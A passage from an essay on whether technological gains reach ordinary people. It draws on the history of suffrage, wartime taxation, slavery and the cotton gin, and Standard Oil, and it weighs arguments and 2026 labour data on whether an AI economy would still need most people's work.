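With the vote, the poor majority can award itself 10 every year, whether or not the rich are afraid of it. That is worth 100, so the poor accept the vote even when threats are rare. The rich lose far more than they would by making occasional payments, but less than they would in a revolution.

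Surprisingly, this implies that a well-organised working class may be slower to get the vote, because it can threaten unrest often enough to make the elite keep redistributing money. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains what happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century. Its elite introduced a welfare state but kept control of the government until the upheaval at the end of the First World War.

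Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later issued a correction to the paper. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in The Journal of Politics, the correction concerns the first proposition, which sets out when the rich will extend the vote. The original rule was that if *q* is low, the rich extend it as soon as a threat appears. One difficulty appears in the example above, where *q* = 0.1. If the poor expect to get the vote at the next threat, 10 now plus that expectation is worth about 57 to them. They would accept that, so the rich would do better to wait. But if the rich always wait, the promise is worth only 19 again and the poor revolt. Neither rule is stable, so the rich would have to be somewhat unpredictable. The basic point still holds, because transfers with no prospect of the vote are worth too little to prevent a revolt.

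The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away again. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have formed parties. It still happened in France, where all men could vote in 1849, new restrictions excluded 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in 1851.

### Did fear of revolt win the vote?

Some politicians said they backed reform to avoid revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first Reform Act, said in 1831 that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He firmly opposed universal suffrage. Riots in Hyde Park preceded the 1867 Act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Swedish conservatives accepted full democracy in November 1918, amid revolution in Russia and Germany and protests at home.

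Politicians can exaggerate danger to get a bill passed, though, and unrest at home may have the same causes as reform. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore used data on European countries from 1820 to 1938 to look at revolutions abroad, which could frighten a government without being caused by conditions at home. One additional revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote and 75 percent higher odds of a major reform.

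The study controlled for income, education, war, inequality and many other factors. Unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the main result. This is good evidence that fear helped to spread the vote. It doesn't test the commitment problem, because the study's version of the model leaves out the option of buying people off.

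Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, is much more sceptical that elites knew what they were doing. He used historians' accounts to judge whether various theories fitted each of 316 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory fitted only about 5 percent. In 67 to 85 percent, depending on the definition of democracy, rulers made a mistake that helped bring them down. For example, Louis-Philippe of France underestimated the opposition in 1848, Augusto Pinochet called and lost a referendum in Chile, and Argentina's generals started and lost a war over the Falklands.

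These classifications depend heavily on judgements about what a ruler could have done instead. Treisman made most of them himself, although an assistant who independently checked 14 cases agreed with him on most. He also looked only at places that became more democratic, so he can't say how often similar mistakes did no damage. But even if he is right about rulers' intentions, ordinary people still mattered. He found popular mobilisation in 75 to 84 percent of cases, and without it rulers could not have lost power by misjudging a crowd.

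Some of the elite may have supported extending the vote out of self-interest. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, point out that some British constituencies before 1832 had as few as 100 voters, while Manchester had no member of Parliament at all. A politician could win a seat with so few voters by handing out jobs and favours. With many thousands of voters, this becomes too expensive, and it works better to promise something that benefits everybody, such as a sewer. Wealthy townspeople who received few of the favours therefore stood to gain from a larger electorate. They needed sewers too, because the cholera that killed 32,000 people in 1831–32 spread beyond the poor districts.

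British spending partly fits this story. Local governments' share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase went to sewers, clean water and paved roads. Poor relief fell from 2 percent of national output in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. We would not expect this if the poor had simply used the vote to take money from the rich. Lizzeri and Persico offer their model as a complement to explanations based on the threat of revolution. Treisman finds that their explanation fits only 1 or 2 percent of his cases, but he thinks early nineteenth-century Britain may be one of them.

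### What voters did with the vote

Even if workers won the vote by frightening people, the vote helped spread the gains from technology only if workers used it to get something. Acemoglu and Robinson think they did. The share of British ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900, and between 1906 and 1914 a Liberal government introduced state pensions and health and unemployment insurance. Inequality also seems to have started falling around the time workers gained the vote. The Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901, although the data are poor and historians dispute them.

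Voting rights and redistribution could expand at about the same time without one causing the other. Aidt, Winer and Zhang (2020), in *Franchise extension and fiscal structure in the United Kingdom 1820-1913*, tested for a causal link by looking for sudden breaks in British statistics. If wider voting rights caused redistribution, taxes or spending should shift suddenly after a franchise reform, but the franchise should not change after a budget change made for other reasons. They found a possible effect of the 1884 Reform Act on total central spending, but it disappeared under other reasonable assumptions. Overall, they found no compelling evidence that wider voting rights caused redistribution through the budget.

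The studies they review have mixed findings. In English and Welsh towns, extending the local franchise sometimes reduced spending on sanitation, apparently because the new voters thought the extra taxes would cost them more than better drains were worth. This fits poorly with Lizzeri and Persico's argument. But research on American states found results consistent with redistribution after the 1960s abolition of poll taxes and literacy tests, which had kept many poor people from voting.

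Governments can also share gains through laws that don't change their budgets. After 1867, Parliament made it easier for unions to organise and strike, which may have raised wages without showing up in tax data. Aidt and colleagues don't cover such laws. Still, the evidence that votes produced large transfers from rich to poor in the nineteenth century is weaker than people usually assume.

### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

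The big increase in taxes on the rich came later, with the world wars. *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, covers two centuries of tax rates in 20 countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America. In *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve told Stanford News that no country's income tax on high earners had exceeded 10 percent before 1914. According to *Taxation as Compensation*, The New Rambler's review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, the average top rate in the rich countries that mobilised for the First World War rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent. In the Second World War, some countries' top rates exceeded 90 percent.

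Scheve and Stasavage found little sign that either democracy or high inequality had this effect without a mass war. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), their earlier study of inheritance taxes, found the same. They attribute the effect of mass war to beliefs about fairness. Governments conscripted people but not capital, and factory owners profited from war orders while other men's sons fought. Even voters who normally favoured equal tax rates could therefore accept higher rates for the rich.

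The Cato Institute's review, *Taxing the Rich*, accepts the connection with mass mobilisation but finds the fairness explanation less convincing. Governments may simply have needed to keep soldiers and factory workers cooperative. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) concludes that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the economic resources to stop the increase. According to *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited*, governments whose countries had lost many factories and buildings raised top rates much less because they worried about discouraging the investment needed for rebuilding.

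Governments needed so many soldiers partly because of the railway. Before it, an army had to carry its food in wagons or take it from the surrounding farms, and a force of a million men would soon have starved. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compiles army sizes for 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, and shrank after about 1970, as missiles became accurate enough to hit distant targets. There was no comparable jump across the great powers with the French Revolution, which is often credited with creating the mass army.

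Countries with more railway track mobilised more of their people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. The railway result is firmer because governments seldom built extra track in expectation of war, so the track probably made the large armies possible and not the other way round, whereas governments may have bought missiles because they had already decided to have smaller armies.

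If this is right, ordinary people's military leverage depended on a particular stage of technology. Scheve expects future wars to involve drones and professional soldiers, and doesn't expect the old tax rates to return. He may be underestimating the need for mass armies, since Russia and Ukraine have both needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers in a war full of drones. It's also encouraging that public services outlasted the conditions that helped create them. In the countries Scheve and Stasavage studied, government revenue rose from an average of 20 percent of national output in 1950 to 43 percent later, even as top tax rates fell. But people in those countries could vote throughout, which may have helped them keep those services.

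### Medieval mills

Both explanations predict that gains will spread poorly where workers can neither leave nor vote. Medieval England is one of Acemoglu and Johnson's main examples. Watermills and windmills raised output, but many peasants owed their lord unpaid work and could not legally leave his land. Lords could also require tenants to use the manor's mill and pay for it, so the mill did not have to compete on price. The abbot of St Albans confiscated the hand mills people could have used to grind their own grain.

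Dizikes reports that peasants were no wealthier in 1300 than in 1100 and that life expectancy was around 25, while the surplus helped to build cathedrals. Johnson calls each of these cathedrals "a symbol of despair and expropriation".

That is too simple. England's population at least doubled in those two centuries, which meant that much of the extra grain fed extra people and the average family had less land. Even generous lords might not have prevented this for long. The mills clearly didn't make most people richer, but it's hard to know how much the lords were to blame.

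The Black Death is a better test, because it reduced the supply of workers without giving them any political rights. It killed between a third and a half of the population in 1348–49. Labourers became scarce and asked for more money. The landowners in Parliament responded in 1351 with a law capping wages at their pre-plague level. Employers broke it because they needed the harvest brought in, and lords took on runaways from other estates. Real wages roughly doubled over the following century. This is strong evidence that competition for workers can raise pay even when the government tries to stop it.

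In much of eastern Europe, however, landlords later responded to labour shortages by tying peasants more tightly to the land. Scarce workers are more valuable to whoever controls their work, but they gain from this only if they are free to work elsewhere.

### The cotton gin

American slavery was the extreme case. In the 1790s southern planters had cotton that British mills wanted but no cheap way to remove the seeds. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, was the first to clean short-fibred cotton, and one machine could produce up to fifty pounds a day, according to the National Archives' *Patent for Cotton Gin (1794)*. The South grew about 3,000 bales in 1790 and more than 730,000 in 1830, according to a table in Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves*. The historian Howard Zinn, quoted in Sky HISTORY's *Southern Slavery*, gives round figures of a thousand tons in 1790 and a million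 tons in 1860.

The Digital Public Library of America's *Cotton Gin and the Expansion of Slavery* puts the enslaved population at 700,000 in 1790. Hardly any of them grew cotton. By 1850, 1.8 million of the 3.2 million enslaved people were producing it, according to Lumen Learning's *The Cotton Revolution*. The enslaved population reached about 4 million in 1860.

Most of this increase came from births, and the enslaved population would have grown even without the gin. But the gin made slavery far more profitable at a time when tobacco was losing value. According to DocsTeach's *Eli Whitney's Cotton Gin Patent Drawing*, the machine relieved enslaved people of picking out seeds, but planters wanted more land and more workers, and put enslaved people on larger plantations where the work was "more regimented and relentless".

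The cotton gin took over one task, made the remaining work more valuable and created an enormous demand for labour, as defenders of technology say machines do. In a free labour market, planters would have had to bid up wages. Under slavery, they bid up the price of enslaved people, and the money went to the sellers. Enslaved people gained no bargaining power from the higher value of their labour because they could not refuse to work or leave. They could not vote either, so they could not use the law to win a share of the gains.

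This counts against premise 1 but doesn't refute it. Mills in Britain and New England competed to sell cotton cloth, and the cheap, washable clothes and sheets they made reached vastly more people than the South enslaved. The gin may therefore have left most people better off. But McKenna says each of his innovations made life better for "all of us", and the gin did not. If a technology can benefit most people while helping to keep four million in slavery, then asking only whether most people benefit leaves out something important.

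The case also shows how far markets can spread gains when workers have no bargaining power. Mills competed for customers, so cloth got cheaper regardless of how planters treated the people in the fields. For the gains to reach workers as wages, they also had to be free to take another job. After emancipation in 1865, the crop and the gins stayed much the same, but freed families could refuse to work in gangs under an overseer. Many did, and they worked fewer hours and kept more of what they grew. But most had no land and soon owed money to landlords and merchants, and by the early twentieth century southern states had taken the vote from nearly all black men. Black children's schools then received far less money than white children's schools.

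## Whether an AI economy would still need most people's work

Freed families in the American South gained after 1865 because planters still needed their labour and the families could now refuse to provide it. Refusing to work gives people bargaining power only if someone needs their labour. Premise 2, that AI resembles earlier technologies in the ways that matter, therefore depends largely on whether the owners of an AI economy would still need most people's work.

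Amodei thinks an AI economy might not need most people's work, and that "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working" as a result. He leaves the historical case to others. The record partly supports him, but governments often made concessions because they needed soldiers or feared revolt, which isn't quite the same as needing people's work, since unemployed people can riot too.

He gives a fairly conventional account of earlier machines, in which a new machine takes over part of a farmer's work and makes the rest more productive. Even when machines do 90 percent of a job, people can do ten times as much of the other 10 percent, so their pay can keep rising. Eventually machines do nearly all the farm work, but the people who leave the land can move to other jobs, as in Thompson's example, because farming uses only some of people's skills.

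Amodei doubts that workers could move into other work if AI took their jobs. AI is improving faster than people can retrain, and it covers most kinds of mental work at once. A junior banker who lost her job would normally try consulting or law, which call for similar abilities, but AI is learning all three. Within a field, AI has tended to overtake weaker workers before stronger ones, so it may first displace people with less general ability, which retraining does little to change. When users find a task that AI does badly, developers train the next model on it, so people can't count on keeping those tasks. He concludes that AI is "a general labor substitute for humans" and would also be good at whatever new jobs people invented.

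He expects AI to take over physical work only a little later, because it can help design robots and then control them. As the head of an AI company, he has a commercial reason to believe in AI's power, though predicting mass unemployment would be an unusual way to promote it.

### Firms and states that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anybody seizing power. People keep companies and governments responsive partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. They also do it without trying, because companies and governments depend on their labour, spending and cooperation, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underestimate because no society has ever been without it.

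In this account, the shift away from human work starts with ordinary competition. A company that lets AI make quick decisions takes customers from one that has people check everything. Software is easy to copy, can run all night and requires no payroll taxes or minimum wage. Once people expect machines to take over a line of work, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate. Money that used to go to workers then goes to whoever owns the machines. Labour has received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. If wages became a small part of income, companies would have much less reason to make what ordinary people want.

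Governments would also depend less on their citizens. They now have a financial reason to educate people and help them prosper, because they tax what people earn. If most revenue came from taxes on AI profits instead, that reason would weaken, as it has in some oil-rich countries. Rulers also have to worry that soldiers and police officers will refuse orders, especially orders to attack people like their own families. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove much of that worry. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring voters or taking away their rights.

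In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer through shares or government payments, but lose their influence over what the economy produces and what the state does. Anyone who accepts premise 3 has to regard this outcome as acceptable. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. This outcome would also refute the forecast of prosperity, but it requires much stronger assumptions, including that governments would let it happen.

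Governments with less reason to heed people won't necessarily stop heeding them. Retired people do no paid work and don't fight in wars, yet rich democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote in large numbers. So a group can keep political leverage for decades after employers stop needing its work. But retired people live in countries that still depend on the work of younger people, who expect to retire themselves one day. No country has yet had an economy in which nearly all adults were unneeded as workers.

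Trammell and Patel also think democracy could survive after labour stops being useful. They suggest that people who aren't needed for production can still have power because they can destroy things, and that AI may give more people this ability, for example by making viruses easier to engineer. They write that, with some imagination, a society might let everyone keep enough power to demand a say in its laws but not enough to cause a catastrophe. They compare keeping this power to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit.

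One of the Kulveit team replied in a comment under the essay that engineered viruses kill people but don't harm machines, so the threat of releasing them would weaken as states came to run on machines. If the threat did work, governments would have a reason to want fewer free people. The reply is persuasive. Trammell and Patel don't describe any destructive power strong enough to deter a government and still safe to give to everyone.

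### Pay and leverage in a simple model

Economists often study whether machines will replace workers with a formula built around the elasticity of substitution, the number Allen put at about 0.2 for early industrial Britain. An economy with an amount of capital *K* and an amount of labour *L* produces

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where *a* is the weight of capital in production and ρ determines how easily capital and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output, which is (1 − *a*)(*Y*/*L*)^(1/σ).

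Suppose *a* is 1/3 and capital grows from 1 to 10 while the number of workers, *L*, stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and output rises from 1 to 1/(1/30 + 2/3), or about 1.43. The wage rises from 0.67 to 1.36. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5, output rises to 2.96, and the wage rises to 1.15. The last column of the table shows how much output the economy would lose if everybody stopped working, which is a rough measure of the loss workers can threaten to cause.

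| σ | Capital | Output | Rise in wage | Labour share | Output lost in a general strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | – | 67% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.43 | 104% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | – | 67% | 89% |
| 2 | 10 | 2.96 | 72% | 39% | 62% |
| 2 | 100 | 16.00 | 300% | 17% | 31% |

When the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers (σ) is 0.5 and the number of machines grows tenfold, their owners compete for the same number of workers. Wages rise, workers end up with 95 percent of income, and the owners' total income falls by about 80 percent. The economy still can't run without workers.

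At σ = 2, workers' pay rises but their leverage falls. The wage rises by 72 percent, while labour's share of income falls to 39 percent. If all the workers walked out, the machines alone would produce 1.11, more than the whole economy produced at the start with everyone working. When capital reaches 100, workers earn four times their original wage, but a general strike would reduce output by less than a third. A study that measured only living standards would show the gain in pay but not the loss of leverage.

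The formula understates workers' power in the short run. Building machines to replace particular people takes years, and a strike by a few power-station engineers can shut down a city. But the owners know how the balance of power is changing and can prepare for it.

More capital can't lower the wage in this formula, however high σ is. More capital raises output per worker, and the wage rises with output per worker unless machines are perfect substitutes for workers. In that case σ is infinite, and the wage stays at 1 − *a* however many machines there are. For workers to become poorer, something else has to change, such as the range of tasks that machines can do.

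Suppose that production needs three tasks and buyers always spend a third of their money on each. Output is then proportional to the cube root of the three amounts multiplied together. There are two machines for every worker, and a machine does as much as a person at any task it can do. At first the machines can do only one task, and workers split their time between the other two. Then engineers adapt the machines to the second task, and all the workers move to the third. Output rises by 26 percent, but the wage falls by 37 percent because workers now get one-third of income instead of two-thirds. The wage would return to its old level only if the number of machines doubled.

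Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, get a similar result from a fuller model in which workers also build the AI. Customer service staff and routine programmers compete with AI directly, so their pay can't stay above the price of AI that does the same work. As AI gets cheaper, they earn less even though total output grows. The pay of doctors and teachers, whom AI helps but doesn't replace, rises in line with output. The engineers who build AI do better still. The ratio of their pay to that of the workers AI replaces depends only on how productive AI is, so training more engineers wouldn't reduce it.

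Jackson and Kanik find that taxes could leave every group better off, since there is more output to share. But in their model, AI never learns to do the work of doctors, teachers or its own engineers, whereas Amodei expects it to learn all three kinds of work.

Rising wages also wouldn't show that an AI economy will keep needing most people's work. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified simulation, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines take over every task within a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. So we would expect good pay in the early years of AI whether people will always have work or are about to lose it.

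### Why labour has stayed scarce

Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay revises the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that the rich tend to accumulate an ever larger share of income. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour needed each other. In their example, a few people own all the oases in a desert. Each owner gains by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging, the desert becomes a swamp, water becomes very cheap and the owners' combined income falls. The benefits go to everyone who uses water. They argue that capital in general has behaved the same way.

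Several kinds of evidence suggest that machines cannot yet do without workers. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent, even though the amount of capital has grown enormously. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which makes sense if labour is scarce. The richest economies have also grown at a fairly steady rate. If machines could already build more machines without workers, each technical advance would have permanently raised that rate.

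Trammell and Patel expect this to change once robots and computers can do everything producers now need people for. Until then, they think that if some important goods still require human labour, demand for it "will go off the charts" and labour's share of income might even rise. Labour's share therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks that machines can't do. Trammell and Patel also accept that wages could be very high after full automation, so their disagreement with Thompson isn't mainly about whether people will be comfortable.

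They don't say when full automation will arrive, but they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The combined answers gave a 25 percent chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2058, and a 50 percent chance by just after 2100. AI has advanced very quickly since the survey.

### Reasons to expect lasting demand for people

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts it will approach 100 percent. Investors add machines only while the return covers the machines' loss of value plus a few percent to compensate investors for waiting. Fast progress makes machines better at replacing workers, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year, investors need a return of about 33 percent. For labour's share to vanish, he says, the return has to stay above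 that level forever, no matter how many machines there are. If the return ever falls below that level, investment stops growing and workers keep perhaps 20 or 30 percent of income.

In the formula above, with σ = 2 and output measured per year, the return on capital falls as capital grows but never goes below about 11 percent. If investors need only 8 percent, they keep adding capital indefinitely and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If they need 20 percent, they stop when capital reaches 6.25, at which point the wage is 50 percent higher than at the start and labour receives 44 percent of income.

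This is a good answer to anyone who thinks labour's share must go to zero. But Albrecht is concerned with inequality and taxes, and his answer does less to address the worry about workers' leverage. Workers whose share of national income fell from two-thirds to a quarter would lose a lot of bargaining power, even if their share then stopped falling.

Other economists appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI chip can produce research worth $100 or handle customer calls worth $20, while a person can handle calls worth $10 and can't do the research. The chip is better at both jobs, but each hour it spends on calls costs its owner $100 worth of research, so the owner earns more by using the chip for research and hiring people for the calls.

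This works only while chips are scarce. If the owner can get another chip for $5 an hour, and it handles $20 worth of calls in that time, nobody will pay a person more than $2.50 to handle $10 worth. Comparative advantage means people have something to sell, but they may not be able to live on the price. Amodei adds that if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, even a tiny cost of dealing with people could make hiring them pointless.

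Thompson argues in Stratechery that people will always want some things from other people because those people are human. He says that listeners like a podcast partly for the host's mistakes, that most people will prefer a human lover to a robot, and that cheap AI pictures may make human art more valuable. As evidence, he notes that Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-made videos, had fallen to 59th in the App Store, behind more than ten social apps full of human posts.

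One app's ranking is weak evidence, and people's preference for humans may not be so firm. Amodei reports that his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, thought Claude, his company's AI model, had a better bedside manner than her doctors. Trammell and Patel point out that machines needn't match people in every way, only come close enough that buyers don't shift most of their spending to the human version. Podcasting also can't provide many good jobs, because one person can entertain millions.

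Still, Thompson is probably right that some demand for human company and human art will last. That demand would give people income, and many of them a purpose, but much less leverage than work like an electrician's. A strike by podcasters would put little pressure on anyone, because people could listen to something else, whereas hospitals and factories depend on electricians. Court musicians have always been in demand too, but few could change a king's mind.

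Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the change will be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that turning advances in AI into useful products is slower than making the advances, and that organisations change even more slowly to use those products well. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and expect much of people's work to be controlling AI.

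Surveys of employers give them some support. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, compare two surveys by the consultancy McKinsey. In the earlier one, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, 14 percent said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change.

Amodei accepts that many companies will be slow to adopt AI, but says this will only delay its effect on jobs, since new companies built around AI can displace the slow ones. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will take decades, people could use that time to secure rights while they can still strike and politicians still fear their votes. Those rights would be hard to win later. But slow adoption would not by itself show that the economy will always need most people's work.

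### Hiring and pay in late 2026

For now, the American economy still needs most people's work. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026). Over the year, hourly pay rose by 3 percent and prices by 3.7 percent, so real wages fell, and the labour force shrank by a million people.

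The slowdown in hiring can be explained without AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links it to interest rates and inflation. One economist whom Rainey quotes called the figures "awesomely strong" because employers can't add many jobs when nearly everyone who wants one has one. A change of 6,000 is also well within the margin of error. AI may even have created jobs that month, since investment in it helped manufacturers add 13,000.

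Signs of AI are easier to find in office work. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the 2005–19 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

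The report attributes part of this gap to AI, but its researchers caution that AI may not fully explain it. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The 1.5 million is the distance from a trend line, not a count of jobs AI has taken. The timing doesn't show how much each cause contributed either, because white-collar employment started falling a few months after ChatGPT's release and about a year after interest rates began to rise. The report's figures on job advertisements point more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, while across the economy it hardly changed. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US's partners include AI companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. It's hard to say which way that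 would bias the findings.

The best evidence that AI is reducing hiring comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than just assisting people. The result held after accounting for shocks that hit a whole firm, which makes interest rates a less likely explanation, and after excluding technology companies.

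*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found almost the reverse. In occupations whose tasks people often give to Claude, real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, most of all for low earners, but employment didn't detectably change. Their data cover whole occupations, so stable employment among older workers could hide job losses among young ones. That doesn't explain why they found an effect on pay when Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had mostly adjusted by changing the number of workers.

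Few workers report losing a job to AI. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,250 Americans that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. The job-loss figure does not count graduates who never got a first job.

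These effects are far smaller than Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so his prediction could still come true. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, expect that the United States could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, though about 11 million workers may have to change occupation.

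If employers do come to need fewer people, they may reduce their workforces mainly by hiring less. The farm labourers of 1830 could see the threshing machines that had taken their winter work, and they knew which farmers used them. But people whom a company never hires cannot organise in its workplace or withhold their work from it.

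## Whether selling a technology to everyone disperses power

People no company will hire can still be customers, and a company that wants their money has a reason to please them. Andreessen's essay for a16z relies on this. His main example is Tesla, which published a plan in 2006 to build an expensive sports car, use the proceeds to build an affordable car, and use those proceeds to build a cheaper one. Musk became the richest man in the world this way. Andreessen points out that Musk would have earned less by selling only to the rich, and less still by making cars only for himself. He expects the owners of AI, who have a possible market of eight billion people, to do the same.

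He treats two claims as one, that everyone gets the product and that customers keep most of its value. Suppose an AI service costs $1 a month per customer to run, and that 100 businesses would each pay $12 a month for it and 900 households would each pay $2. A monopolist that must charge everyone the same price makes a monthly profit of $1,100 at $12 and $1,000 at $2, so it charges $12 and the households go without. If it can charge businesses $12 and households $2, everyone gets the service, but the monopolist keeps the entire gain of $2,000. If rivals push the price down to $1, everyone gets the service and the customers keep the $2,000.

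Andreessen's conclusion therefore depends on rivals, which is why his free-market condition matters. Nordhaus's low estimate of what innovators keep depends on them too.

The comparison with cars has another weakness. Musk can't get rich by driving all his own cars, but a company whose AI can discover drugs or design better AI might earn more by using it than by selling it. Such a company might still sell an older or weaker version to everyone.

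### Use and control

Even when everyone can buy a technology cheaply, the company that owns it may set the terms of use, cut off the supply and decide what to develop next. By 1960 nearly four in five American homes had a telephone, and most of them rented it from AT&T. The company forbade customers to attach anything it had not supplied. It even fought the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece and kept others in the room from overhearing. The federal regulator sided with AT&T until a court overruled it in 1956, and customers did not gain a general right to connect their own equipment until 1968.

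Selling a technology disperses some control when buyers take possession of something that works without the seller. For example, a carmaker that dislikes where an owner drives can't take the car back, and an independent garage can repair it.

For most people, using AI is closer to renting a telephone than to owning a car. They send requests to a company's computers, and the company can change the model, raise the price or close the account. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is more like a car, because people can modify their copies and the publisher can't withdraw them. But the largest models need expensive hardware, and users depend on the publisher for the next version unless they can afford to train one.

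Customers of an AI service can also protect themselves by switching to another company's service if it is nearly as good. Competition can therefore limit an owner's power to set terms even when customers never have the technology themselves. It gives customers less influence over what companies develop, especially if the companies can earn money without them.

### Standard Oil

Standard Oil sold a cheap and popular product while controlling most of its industry. Founded in 1870, it controlled 95 percent of the American oil business by 1878, according to Montague, an early historian of the company. The federal government later alleged that it controlled 90 percent, in a complaint summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Co. v. United States* (1911).

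Its main product was kerosene for lamps. The historian Jang explains in *Kerosene Is King* (2024) that kerosene cost about a seventeenth as much as whale oil and gave better light, and that most American homes were beyond the reach of gas and electricity networks. Speakers at an 1899 conference on trusts in Chicago said that the price of oil had fallen by 75 percent since the company's founding. The company's critics mostly complained that it cut prices to obstruct competitors.

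The journalist Ida Tarbell, who helped turn the public against Standard Oil, published price figures that also show a steep fall. Refined oil for export in New York fell 82 percent, from about 29 cents a gallon at the end of 1876 (her chapter on prices, in Observatory's *The Price of Oil*) to an average of 5.19 cents in 1894 (the part of the same chapter posted on PageTutor). However, refiners were holding the price unusually high in 1876, and prices in general also fell over the period.

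Tarbell denied that Standard Oil deserved the credit for cheaper kerosene. Refiners' costs had fallen as more railroads reached the oil fields, and independent companies had pioneered improvements such as the long-distance pipeline. She found that the margin between crude and refined oil prices narrowed when independents competed hard and widened when Rockefeller regained control. She argued that kerosene would have been even cheaper without him. The economist Jeremiah Jenks had warned in 1900 that the effect of trusts on these margins was hard to interpret.

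The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* gives Rockefeller more credit. It describes his relentless search for savings, which included even removing one drop of solder from each can of kerosene shipped overseas. He may have cut costs and also kept more of the savings than competition would have allowed.

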